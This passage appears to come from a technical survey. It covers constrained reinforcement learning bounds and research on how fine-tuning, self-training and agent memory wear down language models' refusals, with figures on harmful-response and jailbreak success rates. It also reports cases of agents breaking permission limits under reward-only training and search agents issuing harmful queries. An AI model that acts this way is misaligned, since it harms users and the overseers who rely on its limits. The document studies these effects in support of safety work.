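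### Why zero violation takes more data than a small one

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, separate two goals. Under relaxed feasibility, the final policy may exceed the limit by up to $\varepsilon$. Under strict feasibility, it may not exceed the limit at all. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and a simulator, the learner needs roughly

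$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2} \;\;\text{(relaxed)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2} \;\;\text{(strict)}$$

samples. The relaxed rate is the same as for a problem with no constraint. The strict rate also depends on $\zeta$, known as the Slater constant. For an assistant with a 2% cap on harmful answers, $\zeta$ is 2 percentage points, because a model that refuses everything has a rate of zero.

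A strict learner has to aim below the limit by some buffer $\Delta$ that covers its estimation error. It can create this buffer by mixing the best feasible policy with the safest one, using the safest a fraction $\Delta/\zeta$ of the time. The mixture has a margin of at least $\Delta$. If $R$ is the largest possible total reward, the mixture loses at most

$$\frac{\Delta}{\zeta}\,R.$$

This loss stays below $\varepsilon/2$ only if the buffer is at most $\varepsilon\zeta/(2R)$, and the error in the estimated cost can be no larger than the buffer. The data needed is therefore proportional to $R^2/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$. A relaxed learner can have a cost error of about $\varepsilon$, which takes data proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$.

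Vaswani and colleagues illustrate the effect with a choice between two actions. In the assistant's case, suppose it can answer borderline requests openly, for a reward of 1 and a harmful-response rate of $2\% + \zeta$, or cautiously, for a reward of 0 and a rate of $2\% - \zeta$. The best feasible policy uses each style half the time and earns 0.5. Now suppose the learner overestimates the cautious style's rate by 0.1 points and knows everything else exactly. It then uses the cautious style too often:

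| Best available margin $\zeta$ (points) | Share of cautious answers | Reward lost | Relative data to keep the loss at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51.3% | 0.013 | 1 |
| 1 | 52.6% | 0.026 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 55.6% | 0.056 | 16 |
| 0.2 | 66.7% | 0.167 | 100 |

The same error reduces reward by about 13 times as much when the best available margin is 0.2 points as when it is 2 points. An underestimate of 0.1 points would instead push the true rate over the cap by up to 0.05 points, which a relaxed guarantee permits but a strict one doesn't.

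Vaswani and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can beat the strict rate by more than logarithmic factors in the worst case. They construct a family of CMDPs that differ in a single transition probability. Under the limit, this difference changes how often the policy may take the rewarding path, which changes the best achievable reward by at least $\varepsilon$. The same difference would barely affect the reward without the limit, so the learner has to detect a much smaller difference than in an unconstrained problem.

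Requiring strict feasibility multiplies the data needed by about $(R/\zeta)^2$. For an assistant that answers single requests, with rewards from 0 to 1, this factor is 2,500 with a 2% cap and 10,000 with a 1% cap. A factor of around 200 is more realistic for the 2% cap, because harms this rare have only about one thirteenth of the maximum variance.

The relaxed guarantee needs less data partly because it can be very weak when the cap is small. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and a 2% cap on harmful responses, it allows a harmful-response rate of 7%, along with a shortfall of 0.05 in reward. To exceed the cap by at most 0.1 percentage points, a company needs $\varepsilon = 0.001$ for the constraint, which takes 2,500 times as much data as $\varepsilon = 0.05$.

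Liu and colleagues obtain matching results without a simulator. In episodes of $H$ steps, their learner needs about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes for relaxed feasibility and $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ for strict feasibility. But their zero-violation guarantee covers only the policy returned at the end. That policy picks one of the training policies at random for each episode, so its expected cost is the average of theirs. During training, the learner underestimates costs to encourage exploration, so early policies can exceed the limit.

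Strict methods also need to know $\zeta$, or a positive lower bound on it, to set the buffer. Vaswani and colleagues estimate it with extra simulator queries, whose number grows as $1/\zeta^2$. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) acknowledges that $\zeta$ is hard to estimate in practice. If a policy with a known positive margin is available, that margin can serve as the lower bound, because $\zeta$ must be at least as large.

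### Policies that are safe in every plausible world

A learner can avoid violations during training by keeping a set $\mathcal{M}_n$ of all the worlds that are consistent with its data after $n$ episodes. A "world" here is a full description of how states change and what actions cost. The learner runs a policy $\pi$ only if

$$\max_{M \in \mathcal{M}_n} J_C(\pi; M) \le d.$$

If the true world is in the set, the policy's true cost is no higher than this maximum, so the policy is feasible. The learner builds the sets wide enough to contain the true world in every episode with probability at least $1-\delta$. It is therefore pessimistic about costs, but it is optimistic about rewards because a policy that might be very good is worth trying.

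Li and colleagues use this combination for problems with several rewards and several cost limits. Their algorithm must be given a policy that is strictly inside every limit, along with that policy's costs. With high probability, every policy it runs stays within all the limits, and after $T$ episodes the shortfall from the best safe trade-off is of order $1/\sqrt T$.

A known safe policy allows exploration even when the learner knows nothing about the alternative. Suppose the assistant's current behaviour has a harmful-response rate of $c_0 = 1\%$, the cap is 2%, and a new behaviour could have any rate up to $u$. If the new behaviour handles a share $q$ of harmful requests, the overall rate is at most $(1-q)c_0 + qu$. It stays within the cap as long as

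$$q \le \frac{d-c_0}{u-c_0}.$$

| Highest plausible rate of the new behaviour | Share of requests it may handle |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% |
| 20% | 5.3% |
| 5% | 25% |
| 3% | 50% |
| 2% or less | 100% |

With 10,000 harmful requests a night, the new behaviour can handle 101 on the first night. If three of its answers are harmful, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is about 7.5%, and the share of requests it is permitted to handle rises to about 15%. If the current behaviour's rate were not already below the cap, the permitted share would be zero and the learner could never begin. The cap applies to the average over all requests, so people in the 1% test group may still face a much higher rate.

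SOOPER, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), instead explores with a new policy and switches mid-episode to a conservative one when its model suggests that continuing would be unsafe. The conservative policy can come from a simulator or from old data and doesn't have to perform well.

For robots with continuous positions and speeds, the set of plausible worlds is infinite and the maximum is usually too hard to compute. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, draw $M$ random worlds from the learner's model and require the policy to meet a slightly tightened limit in each one. This protects the real system if at least one sampled world is close to the true one. If each sample is close with probability $\rho$, all $M$ miss with probability $(1-\rho)^M$, so the learner needs

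$$M \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\rho)}.$$

In the worst-case bound, $\rho$ shrinks exponentially with the number of state variables. If $\rho$ is $e^{-2}$ for one variable, 95% confidence takes 21 samples. For ten variables, $\rho$ would be $e^{-20}$, and the learner would need about 1.5 billion samples. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer samples kept policies safe in simulation and on real robots, but the theorem doesn't cover sample sizes that small.

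### Why the learner needs a safe policy to start from

An example with two actions and two possible worlds shows why a learner needs a known safe policy. In world A, the first action always causes harm and the second never does. In world B, it is the other way round. The limit on expected harm is 2%. A policy that takes the first action with probability $q$ has an expected harm of $q$ in world A and $1-q$ in world B. These add up to 1, so no policy meets the limit in both worlds.

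Before its first action, the learner has no data, so it must choose its first policy the same way in world A as in world B. No policy is feasible in both worlds, so even if the learner chooses at random, its probabilities of choosing a feasible policy in A and in B add up to at most 1. In at least one of the worlds, the first policy therefore breaks the limit with probability at least one half. Larger batches and better estimators can't change this, because they only help after a policy has run.

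The argument assumes that the learner has no prior information and that even its first policy must be feasible. Vaswani and colleagues need no safe starting policy because their learner queries a simulator. A company can do something similar by having a candidate model answer recorded prompts and showing the answers only to a judge. The company then relies on the prompts and the judge to represent real use, which is another kind of prior knowledge.

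Vignola and colleagues instead assume a rough model of the robot with a known bound on its error. The model helps only if it is accurate enough to identify at least one policy that is safe in every case within that bound, which they must assume separately.

Li and colleagues test how much the learner must know to avoid every violation. If it knows a strictly safe policy but not that policy's costs, it can run the policy and estimate the costs cautiously without any violation. If it knows neither, it first has to search for a safe policy, and the total violation is no longer zero, though it stays below a constant however long training continues.

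If a chat assistant's only constraint is a cap on harmful answers, a safe starting policy is easy to find, because a model that refuses every request never gives a harmful answer. That model is useless on its own, but under a 2% cap, the mixing rule means an untested model could handle 2% of requests while the refusing model handles the rest. If refusals of harmless requests were also capped, the refusing model would no longer qualify, and the company would need a model already known to meet both limits.

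The starting policy must also remain safe. These guarantees assume that the world stays the same throughout learning, but an assistant's users may start sending different requests. A fallback model that gives harmful responses to 1% of last month's requests may give them to 3% of this month's.

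## What happens to refusals when a language model keeps being fine-tuned

The methods described so far measure a cost during training and try to keep it under a limit. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example answers for a new task, and its objective neither measures harmful responses nor limits them. If the training makes the model refuse less often, the developer finds out only by testing for it.

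Researchers usually report the result of such a test as an "attack success rate". When the test consists of plain harmful requests, this is the harmful-response rate. A judge, normally another language model, decides which responses count as harmful.

### One round of benign fine-tuning

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) showed that even training on ordinary, harmless data can weaken an aligned model's refusals.

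How much fine-tuning weakens refusals depends heavily on the task. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) first taught the open model Llama-2-7B to refuse harmful requests. They then fine-tuned it on one of three harmless tasks and tested it on three sets of harmful requests, using the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 to judge the responses. After training on 5,000 school mathematics problems, the model gave harmful responses to 66.0% of requests. The rate was 46.4% after 10,000 Python exercises, but only 6.2% after labelling 5,000 film reviews as positive or negative. In another mathematics run, they also held the model to its earlier outputs on 250 stored safety examples. That run ended at 0.5%, so the rate was probably close to zero before fine-tuning on mathematics.

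A commercial model might lose less, because Alssum and colleagues did the safety training themselves with only 10,000 examples. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues ran a milder test in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026). They took two chat models that had already been aligned by their developers and fine-tuned each on 3,000 random examples from Dolly, a dataset of general instructions. The harmful-response rate rose from 3.2% to 9.8% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 2.1% to 12.7% for Qwen2.5-7B. With other selections of 3,000 Dolly examples, Qwen's rate after fine-tuning ranged from 5.8% to 18.4%.

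A small number of unusual examples can do far more damage than typical ones. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, looked for outliers in Dolly and in Alpaca, another instruction dataset. These examples contained nothing harmful but were atypical for the model. Guan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on different selections and had GPT-4 rate its responses to 330 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5:

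| Fine-tuning data | Average harmfulness, Alpaca | Average harmfulness, Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| The full dataset | 1.38 | 1.61 |
| 100 benign outliers | 3.47 | 3.71 |

The benign outliers did about as much damage as 100 openly harmful examples, which raised the model's score from 1.18 to 3.55. A filter for harmful content would let the outliers through. The full datasets contain the same outliers but raised the score much less, so mixing them with thousands of ordinary examples seems to remove most of the effect. A company that trains on small nightly batches has less of this protection.

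A fine-tuned model can also pass a simple test and still be easier to jailbreak. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined a public medical version of Llama-2-7B-Chat. It refused all 100 plain harmful requests, but it gave harmful responses 18.4% of the time when they manipulated the sampling settings and left out the usual chat format, and 31% of the time under an automated jailbreak attack. Some of this weakness may predate the medical training. Even for plain requests, zero harmful responses in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which is above the 2% cap in the earlier example of the chat assistant.

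### Several rounds in sequence

If each round of fine-tuning makes a model refuse fewer harmful requests, the effect could add up over many rounds. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, tested this with three harmless tasks: completing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. They trained two chat models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, on 5,000 examples of each task, in all six possible orders. After every round, they gave the model 240 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark and used HarmBench's classifier to judge the responses. Before this fine-tuning, Mistral responded harmfully to 52.1% of the requests and Llama to 5.8%.

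| Order of tasks | Mistral after rounds 1, 2 and 3 (%) | Llama after rounds 1, 2 and 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries, questions | 59.2, 72.5, 76.2 | 30.4, 30.4, 43.3 |
| Questions, summaries, code | 65.4, 72.9, 57.9 | 10.4, 22.1, 19.6 |
| Summaries, code, questions | 68.3, 66.2, 74.6 | 28.7, 30.4, 52.1 |
| Code, questions, summaries | 59.2, 75.0, 73.8 | 30.4, 34.6, 33.8 |
| Summaries, questions, code | 68.3, 75.8, 67.1 | 28.7, 38.8, 24.6 |
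| Questions, code, summaries | 65.4, 62.5, 62.5 | 10.4, 22.1, 27.9 |
| Average | 64.3, 70.8, 68.7 | 23.2, 29.7, 33.5 |

Every sequence ended above its starting rate, but later rounds added less on average than the first. On average, Llama's rate rose by 17 points in the first round, 7 in the second and 4 in the third, while Mistral's rose by 12 and 7 points and then fell by 2. The rate fell in eight of the 24 second and third rounds and stayed the same in two. Differences of two or three points mean little with only 240 requests, but some of the falls were large, such as Mistral's drop from 72.9% to 57.9%.

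Six of the eight falls came after training on code. But code training raised Llama's rate from 5.8% to 30.4% when it came first. It seems to have pulled Llama towards a particular level, since Llama's rate after the code round was between 19.6% and 30.4% in every order, whether it had been 5.8% or 38.8% before. Training on science questions raised Llama's rate by 4 to 22 points wherever it came in the sequence, and the sequences that ended with it finished highest for both models. Testing each task on its own would therefore not have predicted the result of the sequence.

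Refusals can decline even when every round of fine-tuning uses the same task. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also split 5,000 code examples into three parts and trained on them one after another. The harmful-response rate rose by 17.5 points for Mistral and 22.9 for Llama. A single round on 5,000 code examples raised it by 7.1 points for Mistral and 24.6 for Llama, so splitting the data led to a larger increase for Mistral but made little difference for Llama. A third model, Gemma-2-9B, was more robust. Its rate rose from 2.1% to an average of 8.5% across the six orders of the original tasks.

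Fine-tuning also made the models less likely to refuse harmless requests. Before training, Llama refused 72.4% of a set of harmless requests that look dangerous, and after three rounds it refused 12.3%. A developer who tracked only complaints about needless refusals would see a clear improvement. Bach and colleagues put Dolly first in their own sequence of tasks to reduce excessive refusals.

That sequence had four rounds: general instructions, school mathematics, medical exam questions and reading comprehension. Across the four resulting models, the harmful-response rate averaged 44.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, 36.7% for Qwen2.5-7B and 16.6% for the newer Qwen3-4B. For Llama, the standard deviation was 22.5 points, which Bach and colleagues attribute to differences between the rounds. The averages are much higher than the rates after their single round on Dolly, but they also used a learning rate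 five times as high for the sequence, so the additional rounds may not explain the whole difference.

*SafeAnchor* (2026) reports that safety losses accelerate. As Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on three domains in turn, its safety score fell from 91.4 to 78.3, 61.5 and 43.6, drops of 13.1, 16.8 and 17.9 points. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado instead found that losses slowed. The two studies used different models, tasks and measures, any of which could explain the difference. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) describes a third pattern, in which models stay stable for several steps and then fail quickly.

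None of these sequences has more than four rounds. An assistant that trains every night would pass that number within a week. The measurements don't show whether its harmful-response rate would then keep rising, level off or fluctuate with each new batch.

### Training on live and self-generated data

In live training, unlike in these experiments, the model's own behaviour produces the next batch of data. Cursor's reports on training with user reactions are about coding quality, so they are not evidence about refusals. OpenAI's update using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data may have changed a production model's behaviour, but the problem was flattery.

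Researchers have instead studied open models that generate their own training data. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model sets itself coding problems and learns by solving them. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps and ran HarmBench every ten steps. The share of safe responses declined gradually. The general-purpose versions of Absolute-Zero start from base models, which haven't had a developer's full refusal training, so this result is only weak evidence of how well such training lasts. But a 70-billion-parameter chat model that learned from tasks in self-generated environments also became less safe.

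The loss was easier to see in an agent that operates a computer. It refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites before self-training, but afterwards it carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites. Its training had concentrated on tasks it had recently failed.

An agent can lose refusals even if its weights stay the same. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent built on the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder write down strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. With these notes in its context, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. The attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, so fewer than half of the requests it no longer refused led to a successful attack. A company that freezes its model but lets it accumulate memories would still need to test whether it keeps refusing harmful requests.

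### Do verifiable rewards preserve refusals?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each response, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the correct one or running code against tests. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* that this training preserves refusals. They tested Qwen2.5 models on five sets of harmful requests before and after training. On average, the rate of harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning and rose by 24.8 points after supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions.

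The average conceals a difference between starting models. These are the rates on the largest set, 1,000 requests from the BeaverTails dataset:

| Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics (GRPO) | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 26.1% | 28.2% |
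| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised, OpenThinker | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised, s1.1 | 9.9% | 50.3% |

Only the specialised mathematics model became safer, and it had answered most harmful requests before training. The rate rose for all three instruction-tuned models, which had refused more of those requests. Two of these increases could be chance, but the 5.8-point rise for the 32-billion-parameter model is nearly four standard errors. On the other four sets, which have between 40 and 178 requests each, the instruction-tuned models show no consistent change. The table supports the claim that reinforcement learning does much less damage than supervised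 fine-tuning, but not that it does none.

Cho and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. Their training objective is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. If $r$ is a possible path through a response to prompt $x$ and $g_x(r)$ is its probability of success, the best policy under this objective is

$$p^*(r \mid x) \;\propto\; p_{\text{ref}}(r \mid x)\, e^{g_x(r)/\beta}.$$

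Training makes successful paths more likely. If success is statistically independent of safety, this doesn't change the expected safety of the response. A harmful request has no correct mathematical answer, so no path earns a reward, and the ideal policy responds exactly as the model did before training.

The argument treats each prompt separately, but a neural network uses the same weights for all of them, so an update that improves its answers to mathematics problems can also change its answers to harmful requests. The KL penalty does little to prevent this. In the 7-billion-parameter runs, $\beta$ was 0.0001, so it would take a KL divergence of 10,000 to offset the reward for one correct answer.

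Fine-tuning can also leave a model's refusals of direct requests intact but weaken them when the model uses tools. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion parameters to answer factual questions with a search engine. When the trained models received harmful requests directly, their refusal scores were within a point of the original models' scores. When a search came before the model could refuse, the trained models sent more harmful queries than the originals and often continued with several more. Their queries' safety scores were up to about 70% lower than the original models'. As training continued, the models answered more questions correctly but did worse on this search test.

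*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) measures whether a model respects limits on what it may do while completing a task, a behavior related to refusal. Under restricted permissions, the original model finished the task safely in 72.9% of attempts. After training that rewarded only task success, it did so in 25.0%, even though its instructions included the limits. When the reward also penalized violations, the rate was 91.7%.

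These results may differ because unsafe behaviour could earn a reward in some tasks but not in others. In mathematics, a harmful answer earns nothing, and refusals changed little. In search, training favours queries that closely follow the user's question because they tend to find the answer, and the model goes on to write such queries for harmful questions too. In the tasks with restricted permissions, breaking a limit could directly increase the reward. User feedback is probably more like search than mathematics in this respect, because a user who asks for something harmful is more likely to approve of an answer than of a refusal.

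The tests also differ. Cho and colleagues put harmful requests directly to the model. Yang and colleagues found no loss in that condition, so the two studies agree where their tests overlap.

### Missing evidence from production systems

Most of these experiments use open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The larger models are those with 14 to 70 billion parameters in the reinforcement-learning and self-training studies, and the 480-billion-parameter agent, whose weights didn't change. None of the experiments follows a commercial assistant's refusals through successive updates on its own users' data.

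Size alone does not appear to protect refusals. In the experiments by Cho and colleagues, mathematics training raised the harmful-response rate on BeaverTails more at 32 billion parameters than at 7 billion. Models of similar size also differed widely, with the same three tasks adding 28 points to the harmful-response rate of Llama-3-8B but only 6 to that of Gemma-2-9B.

A production system might lose fewer refusals than these models, because a developer can mix safety examples into every update, filter requests and responses separately, and reject a bad version before release. It might instead lose more, because it goes through far more updates and some of its users try to obtain harmful answers. To find out, a developer would have to run the same refusal tests on every released version, including those trained on live feedback, and publish the results.

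## Whether noise or systematic drift wears refusals down

Fine-tuning could weaken refusals through random error or through systematic drift. Every update contains random error from its batch, and many such errors might slowly disrupt the weights that refusals depend on. Drift might occur if the data pushes those weights the same way at each update, so that the changes add up. Larger batches reduce random error but not drift. To stop drift, a developer has to change the data, the objective or the directions in which the weights may move.

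### A model of random steps

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* starts from a simple model in which fine-tuning should do almost no damage. Springer and colleagues measure safety by the average log-probability that a model assigns to safe answers, and they assume that the aligned model already has the best possible value. A small change $\Delta$ to its $n$ parameters then costs about $\tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta$. Here $F$ is the Fisher matrix for safe answers, and its largest eigenvalues belong to the directions in which those answers are most sensitive. For a step of length $r$ in a random direction, the expected cost is

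$$\frac{r^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(F)}{2n}.$$

$\mathrm{Tr}(F)$ is the sum of all $n$ eigenvalues, so $\mathrm{Tr}(F)/n$ is the average sensitivity. If only a few directions out of billions are sensitive, this average is tiny.

The result covers a single step. To compare noise with drift over $T$ steps, suppose that $d$ directions share the same sensitivity $\lambda$ and the rest have none. Random steps partly cancel, so the squared distance they cover grows in proportion to $T$. If a fraction $a$ of each step's length always points in the same sensitive direction, the distance itself grows in proportion to $T$. The two costs are

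$$\text{noise: } \frac{\lambda r^2}{2}\cdot\frac{Td}{n}, \qquad \text{drift: } \frac{\lambda r^2}{2}\cdot T^2a^2,$$

so drift costs $Ta^2n/d$ times as much as noise. The table uses purely illustrative values, $d = 100$ and $a = 0.001$. A cost of 1 is that of a single step aimed entirely in a sensitive direction.

| Steps | Drift | Noise, model with 8 billion parameters | Noise, adapter with 10 million parameters |
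|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.0000000125 | 0.00001 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.000000125 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.00000125 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.0000125 | 0.01 |

In the large model, drift weakens refusals 80 times as much as noise at the first step and 80,000 times as much after 1,000 steps. In the adapter, noise weakens them more at first, and drift overtakes it only after ten steps. A random step in the adapter has fewer directions to spread over, so it puts about 0.3% of its length into the sensitive ones, compared with 0.01% in the large model.

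Thirty rounds of fine-tuning do 30 times as much damage to refusals as one round if each round's data sets the direction of drift independently, and 900 times as much if every round pushes in the same direction. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that training on code sometimes restored refusals that other tasks had weakened, so the direction of drift probably differs between tasks.

### How curvature could cause drift

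If the fine-tuning gradient points partly into the sensitive directions from the start, drift needs no further explanation, and its cost grows with the square of training time. Springer and colleagues concentrate on a gradient that starts at right angles to those directions. They treat training as continuous movement against the gradient $g$ of the fine-tuning loss, starting from the aligned model $\theta^*$. After a short time $t$, the displacement is

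$$\theta(t)-\theta^* = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,\nabla g\,g + O(t^3),$$

where $\nabla g$ is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The first term is harmless, because it has no component in the sensitive directions. The second describes how the path bends, and the bend may lead into them. Movement in the sensitive directions then grows as $t^2$. Since the cost is proportional to the square of that movement, it grows as $t^4$.

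In a small example with two parameters, $x$ is how directly a model answers, $y$ is how cautious it is, and the fine-tuning loss is $-x + cxy$. Training starts at $(0,0)$, where the gradient points only along $x$. Once $x$ has grown, lowering $y$ also reduces the loss, so the model becomes less cautious. After training for time $t$, $x \approx t$ and $y \approx -ct^2/2$. With $c = 0.1$, $y$ is about −0.05 at $t=1$, −0.2 at $t=2$ and −0.8 at $t=4$. If the safety loss is $\tfrac12\lambda y^2$, each doubling of training time multiplies it by about 16.

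The theorem requires three conditions, which the paper calls the Alignment Instability Condition. A few directions must account for nearly all the sensitivity, the initial gradient must be almost orthogonal to them, and the bend $\nabla g\,g$ must have a sensitivity-weighted component of at least $\gamma$ in them. Springer and colleagues describe the loss of alignment under these conditions as "structurally inevitable".

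That claim is too strong because the third condition assumes that the path bends towards the sensitive directions, and no theorem in the paper shows that ordinary fine-tuning tasks satisfy that condition. The dynamics also contain no noise, so the result cannot show whether drift does more damage than noise.

The proof also has a gap. Its last step subtracts an error of order $t^3$ from a gain of order $t^4$. For small $t$, the error can exceed the gain (with equal constants, it is 100 times larger at $t = 0.01$), which makes the lower bound negative and uninformative.

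The two-parameter example shows that the gap matters. If the safety cost is instead $\tfrac12\lambda(y + cx^2/2)^2$, the sensitivities at the starting point are the same and all three conditions still hold. But the safest settings now lie along a curve, and the training path bends with it, so the cost grows only as $t^8$. An appendix to the paper allows the sensitive directions to rotate during training, but requires $\gamma$ to exceed a constant that depends on how fast they rotate. This example doesn't meet that condition.

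The experiments test other parts of the theory. Springer and colleagues estimated $F$ from the gradients of 100 safe answers, compressed to 4,096 numbers per weight matrix. A few eigenvalues dominated, as the first condition requires. This is partly a result of the method, because a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues.

They also fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and had Gemini 2.5 Flash score the responses to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. These are the results for the harmless datasets and the openly harmful one:

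| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 general instructions | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 mathematics problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 100 harmful examples | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

The Llama adapters for summaries and mathematics scored 1.10 for harmfulness, no worse than the original model's 1.11, contrary to the paper's claim that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness. Fine-tuning on the same mathematics problems raised Qwen's score to 3.63. Qwen's learning rate was twice as high, which may explain some of the difference.

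Springer and colleagues tried to predict the damage from how far each finished update extended into the sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, this overlap was higher for most of the harmful datasets than for the harmless ones. The measure worked less well for LoRA. The overlap depends only on where training ended, so it would be the same whether noise, an initial push or curvature had moved the weights there. The experiments did not measure $\gamma$ or test whether the damage grows as $t^4$.

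### Why batch noise may do more damage than random steps

The first table assumes that noise spreads evenly over all $n$ directions. Real batch noise comes from differences between the gradients of individual examples, so it is concentrated in the directions in which those gradients differ. If a share $q$ of the noise's squared length falls in the sensitive directions, $q$ replaces $d/n$ in the formula. With $q = 1\%$ and the same $a$ of 0.001, noise would wear refusals down more than drift for the first 10,000 steps. Under the random-step model, batch noise could therefore be an important cause, even though evenly spread noise could not.

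Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether whole fine-tuning updates concentrate in the directions along which alignment changes the weights. They extracted the main directions of the weight changes that turn a base model into an aligned one, then fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on mathematics or on harmful answers. For both kinds of update, the share of squared length in the alignment directions was about the same as in the same number of random directions.

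This result doesn't exclude drift. A drift with $a = 0.001$ puts only a millionth of the squared length in the sensitive direction. Ponkshe and colleagues could not have detected such a small excess, because the smallest set they tested covered 1% of the available directions.

Their second finding is a greater problem for the theory. Moving along the alignment directions changed behaviour more than moving equally far along random ones, but this was true for mathematics as well as for harmful answers. If no sensitive directions are specific to safety, useful training may have to move along the same directions that refusals depend on. Its gradient would then not start at right angles to them, and drift could begin at the first step, even without curvature.

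### The safety basin

Adding random noise to a model's weights shows how much noise its refusals can withstand. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this on four open chat models in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*. They chose a random direction, scaled it in each layer to the length of that layer's weights, and moved the model's weights along it in small steps. At each step, they gave the model 80 harmful requests and checked its responses for refusal phrases.

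Refusals stayed at their original level within a region around the aligned model, which Peng and colleagues call the "safety basin", then collapsed almost at once outside it. General ability declined gradually from the start. All four models were completely broken by the time the norm of the added noise reached half that of the weights.

Safety could change gradually even though the collapse is sudden, because Peng and colleagues made the models always choose their most likely next token. If the probability of starting with a refusal falls from 99% to 51%, the response stays the same, but a further small fall changes it completely. The same effect could produce the sudden failures that Springer and colleagues attribute to the $t^4$ law.

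Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, also added random noise to the weights. Refusals disappeared when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.004 per weight, while usefulness fell slowly. For 7 billion weights, the total length of that noise is

$$0.004 \times \sqrt{7\times10^9} \approx 330.$$

In the same paper, fine-tuning moved the weights a distance of at most about 6, yet some of the fine-tuned models lost many of their refusals. If this is Euclidean distance, which the paper doesn't specify, random noise has to move the weights about 50 times as far as fine-tuning to do serious damage. The direction in which fine-tuning moves the weights would then matter far more than how far it moves them.

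The basin is therefore wider in some directions than in others. *AsFT* (2025) describes it as much narrower in harmful directions than along the direction of alignment. Peng and colleagues plotted the fine-tuning path along the line from the original model to the fine-tuned one, because such a path is nearly orthogonal to any random direction. Training on 100 harmful examples moved Llama-2-7B-Chat further from its starting point with each pass through the data until it left the basin. Adding 100 safe examples kept the model inside.

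Less severe changes can also weaken refusals. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) lists rounding weights to fewer digits, noise in the weights and hardware faults as changes that may do this. If a developer rounds a fresh copy of the model for each release, the rounding error would not accumulate across releases.

Noise and drift can act together. Drift may carry a model almost to the edge of the basin over many updates, and random error then determines which update crosses it. Bach and colleagues point out that one large step can leave the basin where many small ones might stay inside. This is true when the small steps partly cancel, but a steady drift eventually reaches the edge at any step size.

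### Learning rate, batch size and weight averaging

Kim and colleagues argue that poor training settings cause much of the damage from harmless data. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the Dolly set of general instructions and counted a response as harmful if it contained no refusal phrase. They measured usefulness on a scale from 1 to 10 with MT-Bench, a test of instruction-following.

| Training method | Harmful-response rate | Usefulness |
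|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 15.96% | 4.46 |
| Penalty on distance from the original weights | 14.42% | 3.81 |
| Best learning rate, batch size and related settings | 4.62% | 4.89 |
| Weight averaging | 2.70% | 4.33 |

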